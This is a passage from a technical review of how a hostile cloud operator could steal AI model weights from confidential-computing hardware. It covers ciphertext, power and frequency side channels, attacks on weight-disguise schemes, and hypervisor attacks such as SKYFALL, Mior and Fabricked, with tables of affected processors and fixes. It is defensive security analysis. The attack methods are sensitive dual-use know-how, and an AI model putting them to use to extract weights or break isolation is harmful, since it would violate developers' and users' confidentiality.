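Batching reduces part of this overhead. If 64 tokens each pick 8 of the 256 experts at random, together they need about 87% of the experts, so reading every expert's weights adds only about 15% to what the GPU would read anyway. The arithmetic still grows by a factor of 32 if every expert processes every token.

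Giving each expert a fixed number of places would require less arithmetic. The 64 tokens need 512 places, or two per expert on average. If each expert had eight places, with dummy tokens filling any unused ones, the arithmetic would grow by a factor of four instead of 32. But in some batches, more than eight tokens would go to a popular expert. The program would then have to drop some, which changes the answers, or run an extra round, which reveals that the expert was popular. It would also have to move tokens into their places obliviously, much as TENNOR matches requests with buckets.

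Whether this overhead is necessary depends on what the operator can see. If the host can't access the GPU's memory, the operator can't see which experts a kernel reads. But if the experts are on different GPUs, the routing choice determines how much data is sent to each one, and encryption doesn't hide the amount. None of the studies of confidential GPUs discussed so far tested whether an operator could recover routing choices from these amounts.

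None of the systems described so far runs a large language model on a GPU with proven obliviousness. Telekine used GPUs, but only for image networks and graph processing. TENNOR and the system by Umar and colleagues run on CPUs.

### Shuffled and disguised weights

Some developers may prefer to make stolen data hard to use. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to do this, and describe its aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy". It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters their two-megabyte pages around the GPU's memory, and can reshuffle the pages while the service runs. It also sends harmless traffic over the PCIe bus to slow down anyone copying data through it.

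Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S GPUs against an attacker who had already copied the GPU's memory, knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against. With the normal layout, the attacker could reassemble up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the attacker could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's shuffling took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and inference did not slow measurably.

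The test covers one way of putting the pages back in order. The weights remain readable in memory, so a better way of matching pages could defeat CloakLM without breaking any encryption. CloakLM also assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can read the page mappings can undo the shuffle. CloakLM therefore offers little protection against a hostile host operator, who controls the operating system and hypervisor.

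Other schemes, designed for machines where the TEE covers only the CPU, disguise the weights' values or their order within each table. The TEE sends the disguised weights to an unprotected GPU for the large multiplications, then uses a secret key to correct the results. The operator sees everything the GPU handles, so the weights' safety depends entirely on the disguise, and an oblivious access pattern would not help.

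*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such schemes. Seven rely mainly on reordering the columns of a weight table or multiplying them by secret numbers, operations that take little compute. Neither operation changes a column's direction. Doubling the column (3, 4), for example, gives (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning a public model barely changes these directions either, so someone who has the original can match its columns with the disguised ones.

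The attacker in this study controlled the user's device, could read everything outside the TEE and send the model a limited number of queries. Wang and colleagues tested five schemes on models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the attack defeated every lightweight one. It did 1.67 times as well as an attack that used only the model's answers, compared with 1.70 times for stealing unprotected weights. A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes an earlier version would not be exposed to this comparison with public weights.

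*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a weakness that that precaution does not help against. In some schemes the TEE adds secret noise to the numbers it sends to the GPU, and later subtracts the noise's effect from the result. Calculating that effect for fresh noise takes a full multiplication by the weights, which is the work the scheme is meant to spare the TEE. Designers therefore prepare a small stock of noise vectors in advance and mix them in new proportions each time.

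Ten stock vectors can produce noise in at most ten independent directions, no matter how the TEE mixes them, while the data may have thousands. An attacker who observes enough requests can identify the directions of the noise and separate it from the data. Saini and colleagues assumed that the TEE was perfect and that the attacker controlled the rest of the machine and knew the protocol. They recovered the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters.

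Saini and colleagues' attack works on far larger models than side-channel attacks have, because the schemes it targets give the operator the whole disguised model at the start. Using fresh noise for every request would stop the attack, but the TEE would then have to do the large multiplications itself.

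## Leaks that carry values and not addresses

The observations considered so far concern where a program reads and writes, how much data it moves and how long it takes. Under the limited-view premise, the operator can observe nothing else. But the encrypted contents of memory, the processor's power draw and its clock frequency can all vary with the numbers a program handles, even if its code is perfectly data-oblivious.

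### Equal values give equal ciphertexts

Memory encryption can mix a fresh number, called a nonce, into every write so that the same value produces a different ciphertext each time, but the processor must then keep track of every nonce. *Obelix* (2025) explains that the first version of SGX could do this because it protected only a small amount of memory, but that the method does not scale to virtual machines with gigabytes of memory. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and newer versions of SGX therefore use deterministic encryption, in which the same value at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

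Yuan and colleagues write the scheme as

*m* = *T*(*a*) and *c* = *P*(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*.

The function *T* turns the address *a* into a mask *m*. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which gives a 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. *P* is encryption under a secret key, *v* is the value and *c* is the ciphertext. The key stays the same while the virtual machine runs, so *c* depends only on *v* and *a*. According to AMD's guidance for software developers (2022), *P* in its version is AES, a cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, and the mask also depends on a random number that the processor draws when it starts.

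A toy version with four-bit values shows the result. The program writes three times to an address whose mask is 0110, and the second write repeats the first. It then writes the first value to another address, whose mask is 1011:

| Write | Value *v* | *v* ⊕ *m* | After encryption by *P* | Ciphertext *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0011 | 0101 | 1110 | 1000 |
| 2 | 0011 | 0101 | 1110 | 1000 |
| 3 | 1001 | 1111 | 0010 | 0100 |
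| 4, at the other address | 0011 | 1000 | 0111 | 1100 |

An operator who can read encrypted memory sees only the last column. From it, the operator can tell that the second write repeated the first and the third did not, but can't learn the key or any of the values. AMD also describes how an attacker who knows that the program stored a zero at some address at a certain moment can record the ciphertext and recognise a zero there later.

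Oblivious code can leak values through ciphertext because it hides a decision by performing the same reads and writes either way. AMD's example is a conditional swap, a common step in elliptic-curve cryptography. The program reads two values, *A* and *B*, uses masks to swap them if a secret bit is 1, and writes the results to the same two locations. The addresses and instructions are the same for either bit. But if the bit is 0, the program writes back the values that were already there, so neither ciphertext changes. If the bit is 1, both change unless *A* and *B* are equal. The operator can therefore learn the secret bit by comparing the ciphertext before and after the swap.

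This is the ciphertext side channel, which Li, Zhang and colleagues described in *CIPHERLEAKS* (2021). *Cipherfix* (2022) reports that they and later researchers extracted cryptographic keys from constant-time software in SEV-SNP virtual machines.

The attack needs both deterministic encryption and access to the ciphertext. On AMD's processors, the hypervisor could read the encrypted memory of its guests. Intel's processors block such reads. Yuan and colleagues note that under TDX, an outside program that tries to read protected memory gets zeros. An attacker would need physical access to an Intel machine, for example to record the memory bus with an interposer.

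### What HyperTheft recovered

A model's weights produce no repeated writes, because the program loads them once and then only reads them. The repeats come from intermediate results. These have many digits, so two are rarely equal, but activation functions make equal results much more common. ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Sigmoid and softmax map a huge range of inputs to values between 0 and 1, and rounding makes many of those values identical.

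The two small models whose memory accesses were identical show how this exposes weights. The second neuron has weights 0 and 3 in Model A and 1 and −2 in Model B. Suppose both models apply ReLU without a branch and process the inputs (4, 5) and then (5, 6). Model A writes 15 and then 18 to address 107. Model B's sums are −6 and −7, so it writes 0 there both times. An operator who sees ciphertexts can tell the models apart because the ciphertext at that address changes only for Model A.

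A bit of this kind reveals far less than a weight's value. In HyperTheft, Yuan and colleagues considered it infeasible to recover the original weights from such bits and instead aimed for weights that do the same job. They trained a separate network on recordings from their own models. Given a recording of an unknown model, this network produces weights for a substitute model.

The attacker controls the host and reads ciphertexts while the victim's model runs, without sending it any queries. The attacker must know the type of input, such as medical images, and whether the model sorts inputs into classes or predicts a number, but doesn't need to know the model's architecture or the particular classes. One recorded run is enough for a task with two classes, while a task with ten classes requires at least ten runs.

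Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights and report test accuracies of 77% to 97%. A selection of the results shows how much depends on the task:

| Task | Attacked network | Its accuracy | Accuracy with generated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits | ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Two handwritten digits | Vision Transformer, attention layers only | 94–98% | 91–97% |
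| Chest X-rays, two classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Small photographs, two classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Photographs, ten classes, five-layer substitute | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| Photographs, ten classes, eight-layer substitute | ResNet | 90–95% | 76–83% |
| Photographs, ten classes, vote of 21 five-layer substitutes | ResNet | 90–95% | 91–94% |

The fifth row falls below the advertised range. Most of the tests had only two classes, where guessing gives 50%, so 77% is less impressive than it seems. The ten-class result is stronger because guessing would give 10%, and because Yuan and colleagues had trained their network on a different collection of photographs with no classes in common.

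The stolen weights have some value even when they are inaccurate. An attacker who trained a substitute only on the victim's answers needed queries equal to at least 80% of the victim's training set to match the victim's accuracy. Starting from the generated weights cut this to about 15%. The substitutes also helped an attacker guess whether a given picture had been in the training data. The guesses were right 57% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 67% to 81% with the real weights.

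Yuan and colleagues identify the attacked models by architecture, not by number of weights. The standard versions of these architectures range from about 60,000 weights for LeNet to about 138 million for VGG-16. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the TEE protected the Vision Transformer's attention layers and that the rest of the model was public, so their attack reconstructed only those layers. The substitutes for the other image models had five or eight layers and were much simpler than most of the networks they replaced.

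The evidence from real hardware is also limited. The published tool for recording every memory write on AMD did not work with the firmware that Yuan and colleagues needed, so they used Intel's Pin, a program that logs memory accesses, to simulate the recordings for every network except the Vision Transformer. They report that simulated and real recordings were identical for programs that both tools supported, and that the attack still worked when the recording missed 63 of every 64 writes.

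This attack seems unlikely to work on a large language model. Such a model has no short list of classes to learn one by one, and an eight-layer substitute could not imitate it. A confidential GPU also removes most of the signal, because the host cannot read the intermediate results in the GPU's memory and the cipher on the staging buffer is not deterministic.

The CPU code that decrypts the weights file is more exposed, because the first ciphertext attacks recovered cryptographic keys in full.

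Yuan also applied the ciphertext side channel to users' data in *CipherSteal* (2025), which recovers inputs rather than weights. Yuan's doctoral thesis, *Side Channel Analysis for AI Infrastructures* (2024), covers both attacks and compares recovered images with the originals. It also reports that optimisations in compilers such as TVM and Glow, which turn a network into a stand-alone program, make the leak larger.

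### AMD's replies and what they leave open

AMD answered *CIPHERLEAKS* in 2021 with an update for third-generation EPYC processors called VMSA Register Protection. Whenever control passes from the virtual machine to the host, the processor saves its registers in memory. The update scrambles these saved values with a new random number each time. It doesn't cover the rest of the machine's memory, and AMD's guidance of 2022 left that to programmers. It proposes several ways to make a ciphertext change on every write:

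- *Padding* puts a random number or a counter next to the secret in the same 16-byte block.
- *Masking* combines a larger piece of data with a fresh random value before storing it.
- *Movement* writes the result to a new address, so that the ciphertext there differs from the old one whether or not the value changed.

Doing this by hand is laborious, so researchers have automated it. *Cipherfix* takes an existing program, traces which memory can hold secrets, and hardens the program without recompiling it. *CipherGuard* (2025) adds the protection during compilation, and its tests cover cryptographic applications. *Zebrafix* (2025) interleaves the secret data with other values. These tools suit the code that handles the key to the weights better than a whole neural network, whose intermediate results fill far more memory. For networks, Yuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a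 tiny random error to each intermediate result before the program writes it, because networks tolerate small errors.

Deterministic encryption has also allowed more direct attacks. A hypervisor can move a guest's encrypted pages to a new address in memory, and the hardware then re-encrypts them for that address. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) chose the new addresses precisely and leaked kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords from SEV-SNP machines. An operator who can do this obtains the contents of memory, so the isolation premise fails too.

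AMD's hardware defense is ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. Bonzini, a maintainer of KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, writes that the host reads only 1s instead. AMD's *SNPeek* notice, a reply to the researchers who built a leak-testing toolkit, presents the feature as new with Zen 5 processors and lists three earlier EPYC series as affected. Linux support came later than the hardware, and Christopherson was still handling the ninth version of the patches in September 2025 (*Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support*).

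The developer distrusts the host, but the host has to switch on ciphertext hiding. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, a virtual machine can require the feature to start, and the attestation report shows the developer whether it is active. A key service can therefore withhold the weights' key from any machine that lacks it. On older processors, or where the feature is off, the limited-view premise fails against an operator who uses only software.

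Park and colleagues, who recovered architectures from SGX, published several objections to HyperTheft in 2026. One is that HyperTheft relies on a weakness of AMD processors. SGX on single-socket servers uses non-deterministic encryption, and even an administrator with full privileges cannot read SGX ciphertexts, so an attacker would have to use a physical method, such as tapping the memory bus, and cope with noise. This objection is sound, and it matters to a developer who can choose between Intel and AMD servers.

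They also write that a microcode patch can mitigate the method behind *CIPHERLEAKS*, on which HyperTheft draws. This claim is less convincing, because AMD's 2021 update protects saved registers, while HyperTheft uses the results that a network writes to ordinary memory.

Their last objection is that HyperTheft works better when the attacker knows the architecture. Yuan and colleagues' figures only partly support this. Knowing the architecture made little difference with two classes. With ten classes, it raised accuracy for ResNet from 68–73% to 77–83%, but an eight-layer substitute did about as well without that knowledge.

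### Power, clock frequency and electromagnetic emission

Ciphertext hiding addresses one signal, but others come from the electricity a chip uses to compute. A chip stores each bit as a voltage, and changing a bit takes energy, so overwriting 0000 with 1111 takes more energy than overwriting it with 0001. The current that supplies this energy also creates a small electromagnetic field around the chip. Researchers usually model these signals by counting either the 1s in a value or the bits that change when one value replaces another.

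A layer of a neural network adds up its products one at a time, so the weights determine how many bits of the running sum change at each step. In the first neuron of Model A, the sum goes from 8 to 3 (1000 to 0011 in binary), which changes three bits. In Model B it goes from 28 to 33 (011100 to 100001), which changes five. Both models run the same instructions at the same addresses. On a real chip, thousands of such changes happen at once, so an attacker has to average many measurements to isolate one.

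*BarraCUDA* shows what this requires on a GPU. The researchers removed the heatsinks from two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards and placed a probe beside the chip, near components of the power supply. They assumed an attacker who knows the model's architecture and inputs and has an identical board to practise on. Their target was EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with millions of weights:

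| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
| Layers recovered | The first two convolutional layers | The first convolutional layer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Measurements needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect measurements | 10 days | 1 day |

Unlike HyperTheft, this attack recovers the original weights. After the measurements, recovering each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computation. The researchers could not afford to extract the whole network, but they believe that a well-funded company or a state could. The work can run in parallel, so time alone would not prevent the extraction of a small model, but at the same rate ten thousand computers would need over a thousand years to recover a trillion weights.

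The researchers did not attack a data-centre GPU. They expect that attacking one would take more equipment, perhaps several probes, because the chip has many more processing units. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice does not help a developer who rents hardware, because the operator already has physical access. As defences, the researchers suggest shielding, added noise, shuffling the order of the multiplications or masking the values, but they note that masking slows the computation.

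Other accelerators leak in the same way. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues measured emissions from Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small chip for devices outside data centres. Their attack also needs physical access, but it recovers users' inputs rather than weights.

Many chips measure their own power, so an attacker doesn't always need a probe. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read the power and temperature of an NVIDIA A40 about seven times a second, using a standard tool that needs no administrator rights. The attacker they considered rents one part of a GPU while the victim's model runs on another. From two-minute recordings, they identified a language model's family, out of four, with an average accuracy of 89%. Within each family, they always distinguished the variants, which differ in the number of layers or attention heads.

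In these tests, the attacker only had to identify which of a few known models was running, and picking correctly among four candidates every time is much easier than describing an unknown architecture. Seven readings a second are far too few to follow single multiplications, and the attack recovered no weights. NVIDIA replied that operators should disable these readings for confidential computing. No other customer shares a confidential GPU, but the host operator can probably still measure how much power the server draws.

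Power readings from a CPU can expose a key. In PowerHooK, an attack on SEV-SNP, researchers at Graz University of Technology made the processor repeat parts of the victim's code speculatively. This amplified a coarse power signal enough for them to extract bytes of an AES key. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and access to RAPL, the processor's built-in power meter. AMD (2026) replied in August that the attack was another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and pointed to a setting that denies the hypervisor access to RAPL. The affected products include the EPYC 9005 series, so buying AMD's newer processors does not remove this leak.

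Hertzbleed exploits differences in power use without needing a power meter. Modern processors lower their clock frequency when they approach a power or temperature limit. If the data affects power use, it also affects the frequency and therefore the program's running time. Anyone who can send requests to the server can measure that time. The original 2022 attack recovered a full key from a constant-time implementation of SIKE, an encryption scheme that cryptographers have since broken by other means.

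Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *DVFS Frequently Leaks Secrets*, later tested how widely the effect applies:

- Against Classic McEliece, another encryption scheme, they recovered an encrypted message after 17.5 days of requests over a local network.
- Against signatures in BearSSL, a very carefully written cryptographic library, they found a measurable difference but estimated that extracting the key would take over 200 days. They do not call that practical.
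- In Google's Chrome browser, a malicious web page could read one to three pixels per second from another site, because the power draw of the graphics unit built into the processor affected the CPU's frequency.

BearSSL's leak comes from the techniques that make it oblivious. Its code scans a whole table with masks and performs dummy operations on all-zero numbers when part of the secret is zero. These operations use slightly less power, which changed the processor's frequency by less than 0.1% on an Intel Core i7-8700.

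Attackers have used Hertzbleed to recover keys, messages and pixels, but no weights. The attacks on cryptography depended on holding the processor in the same state for a long time while one secret bit affected everything it did. No single weight affects a large model's computation that much. *New Hertzbleed side channel attack affects Intel AMD CPUs*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency team (HKCERT), reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a microcode patch. Intel did not consider the attack practical outside a laboratory, and AMD suggested masking secrets or changing keys regularly.

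### Processors that react to values

A processor can also use a value as an address when the program does not. To save time, some chips predict which data a program will need next and fetch it early. GoFetch, an attack published in 2024, exploited an Apple prefetcher that checks whether the values it loads look like memory addresses and, if one does, fetches whatever is at that address. A number can therefore leave a trace in the cache even if the program treats it purely as data and follows every rule of constant-time coding.

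An attacker running a program on the same machine, without administrator rights, recovered keys from constant-time cryptographic software on Apple's M1. Large models rarely run on rented Apple processors, so the result matters here mainly as a warning that constant-time source code does not guarantee that secrets stay hidden. Intel's AMX unit, which finishes sooner when its operands contain zeros, is a closer example for neural networks.

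Processor makers have responded with modes in which each instruction in a documented set takes the same time whatever values it processes. Intel's is called data operand independent timing (DOIT), and Arm's is called data-independent timing (DIT). On Apple's M3, switching on DIT also disables the prefetcher that GoFetch exploited, but on the M1 and M2 it does not.

These modes restore the fourth rule of constant-time code, about instructions whose duration varies, but they don't keep the clock frequency constant. Wang and colleagues ran their BearSSL test on an Intel Core i7-12700K with DOIT off and then on, and found that the frequency depended on the secret either way. An instruction that takes the same number of clock cycles for every value can still vary in duration, because the length of a cycle changes with the frequency.

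Large models do most of their multiplications in the GPU's matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. Intel's and Arm's modes apply to CPU instructions, so a developer would need a separate guarantee from NVIDIA, and it is unclear whether one exists. *BarraCUDA* doesn't help answer this because the code under attack used ordinary arithmetic instructions, although the Orin Nano has tensor cores.

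A useful guarantee would have to state that a matrix multiplication takes the same number of cycles for all operands, including zeros. It would also have to cover the clock frequency, which is harder to promise. Data-centre GPUs have power limits (300 watts for the A40), and a GPU that reaches its limit has to slow down. If the weights affect the power draw, they probably also affect the GPU's speed at that limit.

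Without a guarantee, a developer can run two models of the same shape but with different weights at full load and compare their running times. A difference would break the limited-view premise, but it would reveal very little. Even if the operator could distinguish a thousand running times for one step, each measurement would reveal at most ten bits, and some of those bits would reflect the users' inputs.

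## Attacks by a malicious host that need only software

The isolation premise relies on the TEE to stop the operator from reading the weights directly. Since 2015, researchers have attacked TEEs as a hostile operator could, by controlling the server's software without opening the case. Some of these attacks expose only access patterns and timing, and data-oblivious code would in principle defeat them. Others read the contents of registers and caches or take over the protected virtual machine, which data-oblivious code cannot prevent.

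### Watching pages, cache lines and instructions

In 2015 Xu, Cui and Peinado described the first controlled-channel attack, in which a hostile operating system records the pages that an enclave uses. They reconstructed whole text documents and the outlines of pictures from these page lists alone. Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of a small neural network with SGX-Step, a single-stepping tool released in 2017. A similar tool, SEV-Step, works on AMD's confidential virtual machines.

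TDXRay, from 2026, is a set of tools for Intel TDX that runs on the host. According to AMD's *TDXRay* (2026), the company's response to the research, it combines four techniques to trace which pages and cache lines a confidential virtual machine uses. A page normally holds 4,096 bytes, so tracing cache lines narrows each access to one of 64 lines within a page. Qu and colleagues assumed an observer of this kind when they designed TENNOR for TDX, and TDXRay shows that their assumption was justified.

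AMD received the paper so that it could check its own processors. It replied in May 2026 that all the techniques were known, documented and outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, the set of attacks the product has to resist. AMD saw no new vulnerability and offered no fix, but its notice lists four series of EPYC server processors as affected, from the 7003 to the 9005. It advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets "where appropriate".

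AMD has held this position for years. *CacheWarp* (2024), a paper about a different attack, mentions that AMD had already acknowledged that Prime+Probe, a well-known way of observing caches, works against every version of SEV. In 2026 AMD repeated its advice about constant-time code in its reply on the SNPeek toolkit and in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* (2026). It has closed some channels in hardware, but still leaves developers to prevent leaks through pages and caches. Zen 5 processors have PMC virtualization, which AMD presents as an answer to leaks through performance counters. Sander and colleagues used such leaks to follow the branches of a decision tree.

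Intel likewise makes developers of SGX programs responsible for memory accesses that depend on secrets. This is probably the best argument for protecting weights with oblivious code. The chip makers have said they will not close these channels, so developers have to close them in their own code, including the routine that decrypts the weights file.

### Reading registers and caches

A processor saves time by running instructions before determining whether the program needs them or has permission to run them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. In a transient-execution attack, an attacker can use these traces to work out secret values.

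Foreshadow, published in 2018, read the data of SGX enclaves out of the processor's first-level cache. It also extracted a key that signs attestation reports, which an attacker could have used to pass off an ordinary program as a genuine enclave. Downfall, which Daniel Moghimi published in 2023, leaked the contents of vector registers on several generations of Intel processors. A CPU uses those registers to multiply many numbers at once and to speed up AES encryption, so both weights and keys pass through them. Intel fixed the flaw with new microcode, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor, and warned that some programs might lose up to half their speed.

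Oblivious code doesn't help against an attacker who can read the contents of the cache. For example, a program may scan all eight entries of a table to hide which one it wants. This hides the index, but it also brings all eight entries through the cache, where the attacker can read them without knowing the index.

In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public SKYFALL, the latest attack of this kind, which targets AMD processors. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws found through research at Microsoft and ETH Zurich. The Hacker News reported that AMD learned of these flaws in June 2024. They became public in July 2025.

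*SKYFALL* traces the leak to a shortcut in the first-level cache. Data from a given address can sit in one of several places there, and the processor predicts which one from a short hash of the address. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the processor can pick somebody else's data before it finishes its check. Earlier attacks relied on hashes of virtual addresses, which ordinary programs use. *SKYFALL* finds that the processor also hashes physical addresses and those of its own internal memory, so data from a confidential virtual machine can collide with an address that the attacker chose.

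The SKYFALL attack requires control of the hypervisor. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when a virtual machine failed to start, the processor left part of its saved state in the cache without the usual cleanup. Researchers used this to read saved register values, including a disk-encryption key. To get the key, they altered the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say that in a real attack, a hypervisor could step through the virtual machine until the key was in the registers. SKYFALL also exposed decrypted microcode patches and memory that AMD reserves for firmware.

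A few registers hold very little compared with two terabytes of weights, but they can hold a disk-encryption key, which is much like the key to a weights file. Constant-time encryption code would not protect that key, because the processor has to hold it in registers regardless of the order of memory accesses.

### Taking over the virtual machine

Attacks on integrity change what a protected program does or the settings that protect it. They can expose secrets, because a host that can rewrite a virtual machine's protections can usually then read its memory. Taking over the virtual machine also defeats NVIDIA's confidential mode.

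*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes an attack on the part of AMD's processors that tracks the stack, where a program stores the address to return to after each function call. The hypervisor can change an undocumented setting to shift the pointer to the top of the stack, so that the program returns to the wrong place or with the wrong result. Theobald (2026), in an article also titled *StackWarp* from the team's institute, CISPA, describes attackers skipping password checks, running their own code and finally controlling the whole virtual machine. The team demonstrated attacks on the login program OpenSSH, on sudo, which grants administrator rights, and on RSA keys. A fixed access pattern does not protect against this attack, because oblivious programs also call functions.

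Theobald lists Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors as vulnerable when hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core, is on. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the EPYC 7001 and 7002 series, which use Zen 1 and Zen 2, as not affected. Both can be right, because SEV-SNP arrived only with Zen 3, and the older chips may have the flaw but not the protection it breaks.

Four more attacks from 2026 are aimed at the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small separate processor on AMD's chips that sets up SEV-SNP and signs the attestation reports. As the server starts, the PSP fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. The PSP reaches main memory through the Infinity Fabric, the network that joins the parts of the chip, and the host can configure some of that network. Researchers at ETH Zurich, who publish these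 attacks under the name XCA, turned this against the PSP in different ways:

- Fabricked misrouted the PSP's writes, so that they never reached memory.
- BreakFAST, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, tricked the PSP into writing values that the attacker controlled.
- Staleus left the routes alone but made the PSP ignore newer data in the main cores' caches, so that it worked with outdated values.
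- Mior sent the PSP's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control.

With Fabricked, a malicious host could read a virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports without physical access. According to Uko's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) refers to "some Zen 5-based products" but also lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors, so a developer should assume that all three generations need the update.

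AMD's advisory, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes Staleus as a risk of lost updates and corrupted data, and adds that a practical attack has to win a race that demands precise timing. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), by contrast, reports a 100% success rate on two processors, an EPYC 9124 and an EPYC 9135, with no single-stepping and no special code in the victim. Customers can forbid SEV-SNP's debug mode, which lets the host access a virtual machine's memory. In XCA's demonstration, the hypervisor forged the PSP's record of the customer's choice, switched debug mode on, and could then read and write that memory. XCA's account is more convincing because it follows the attack from stale data to readable memory, and AMD's advisory gives no reason why the last step should fail.

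Mior had the same result. The team left part of the Reverse Map Table uninitialised, which let the hypervisor rewrite the table's protections and enable debugging on a machine where it was forbidden. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team got a malicious virtual machine to present an attestation report that described a harmless one. A developer who trusted such a report would release the key for the weights to a program chosen by the operator. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

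Mior requires more than Staleus does. The host has to control the BIOS as well as the hypervisor, and it needs a device such as a graphics card. XCA's *Mior* (2026) still classes it as a software-only attack and points out that AMD, in its own threat model, tells customers not to trust the BIOS. A cloud provider could easily meet these conditions, but an intruder who controlled only the hypervisor might not.

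Earlier attacks had shown that a hypervisor could interfere with a confidential virtual machine. CacheWarp disrupted the virtual machine's memory writes. *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) sent it malicious interrupts and broke both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. *RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the Reverse Map Table on every AMD generation that supports SEV-SNP.

### Which attacks oblivious code would have stopped

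The table covers the attacks described above. It leaves out ciphertext side channels, which on older AMD processors also need only software, but they would get a "no" as well.

| Attack | Made public | Protection attacked | What the host could obtain | Would oblivious code have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled channels | 2015 | SGX-style enclaves | Which pages the program used | Yes, in principle |
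| SGX-Step | 2017 | SGX | Accesses and timing, one instruction at a time | Yes, in principle |
| Foreshadow | 2018 | SGX | Cache contents, including an attestation key | No |
| Downfall | 2023 | SGX and ordinary programs | Contents of vector registers | No |
| CacheWarp | 2023 | SEV-ES, SEV-SNP | Faults in the program's writes | No |
| Heckler | 2024 | SEV-SNP, TDX | Data in the virtual machine, and changes to it | No |
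| RMPocalypse | October 2025 | SEV-SNP | Control of the machine's memory protections | No |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the virtual machine | No |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | SEV-SNP | Memory contents, forged attestation | No |
| BreakFAST | 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of values that the PSP writes | No |
| TDXRay | 2026 | TDX | Which pages and cache lines the machine used | Yes, in principle |
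| Staleus | June 2026 | SEV-SNP | Memory contents, and changes to them | No |
| SKYFALL | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Saved registers, a disk-encryption key | No |
| Mior | November 2026 | SEV-SNP | Memory contents, forged attestation | No |

Three of the fourteen get a "yes". That proportion means little, because the table leaves out dozens of papers on caches and page faults, each of which would add a "yes". The consequences differ more, since nobody has shown how to recover a large model's weights from its memory accesses, whereas an operator who can read memory can copy the key or the weights directly.

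### Fixes and severity scores

AMD has supplied or announced fixes for all five AMD processor flaws in the next table. The scores use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Attack | Processors | What the host must control | Fix | Maker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDXRay | Intel processors with TDX | The host's software | AMD's advice for its own chips: constant-time code | — |
| StackWarp | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Hypervisor, with hyperthreading on | Microcode in July 2025, platform firmware from June to December 2025 | 3.2 (CVSS 3.1) or 4.6 (CVSS 4.0) |
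| Fabricked | EPYC 7003 to 9005 | Administrator rights on the host | Platform firmware in November and December 2025 | 5.9 |
| Staleus | EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Hypervisor | Platform firmware in November and December 2025 | 4.0 |
| SKYFALL | EPYC | Hypervisor | Microcode in August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | — |
| Mior | EPYC 9135; the team suspects Zen 3 and Zen 4 too | Hypervisor, BIOS and an attached device | SEV firmware in August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | — |

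The CVSS scores are a poor guide to the danger for weights. A flaw gets a lower score if only an administrator can exploit it. That makes sense on an ordinary server, where the administrator can read everything anyway, but a TEE is meant to keep the administrator out. AMD also scored StackWarp, Fabricked and Staleus as threats to integrity alone, not confidentiality.

A flaw in AMD's May 2026 bulletin shows how much that second choice matters. Like Fabricked, it requires administrator rights, and AMD rates it harder to exploit. But it could let an attacker run code on the PSP, and AMD (2026) scored it 8.5, counting the loss of both confidentiality and integrity. Staleus would also have scored higher than 4.0 if AMD had counted the memory it made readable.

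The ETH Zurich researchers reported Fabricked in August 2025 and Staleus in September. By mid-December, AMD had given server makers firmware releases that fixed both, which is fairly quick for a processor flaw. The server makers then have to build the firmware into a BIOS update, and the cloud provider has to install it. AMD's versions for embedded processors came later, in one case not until April 2026.

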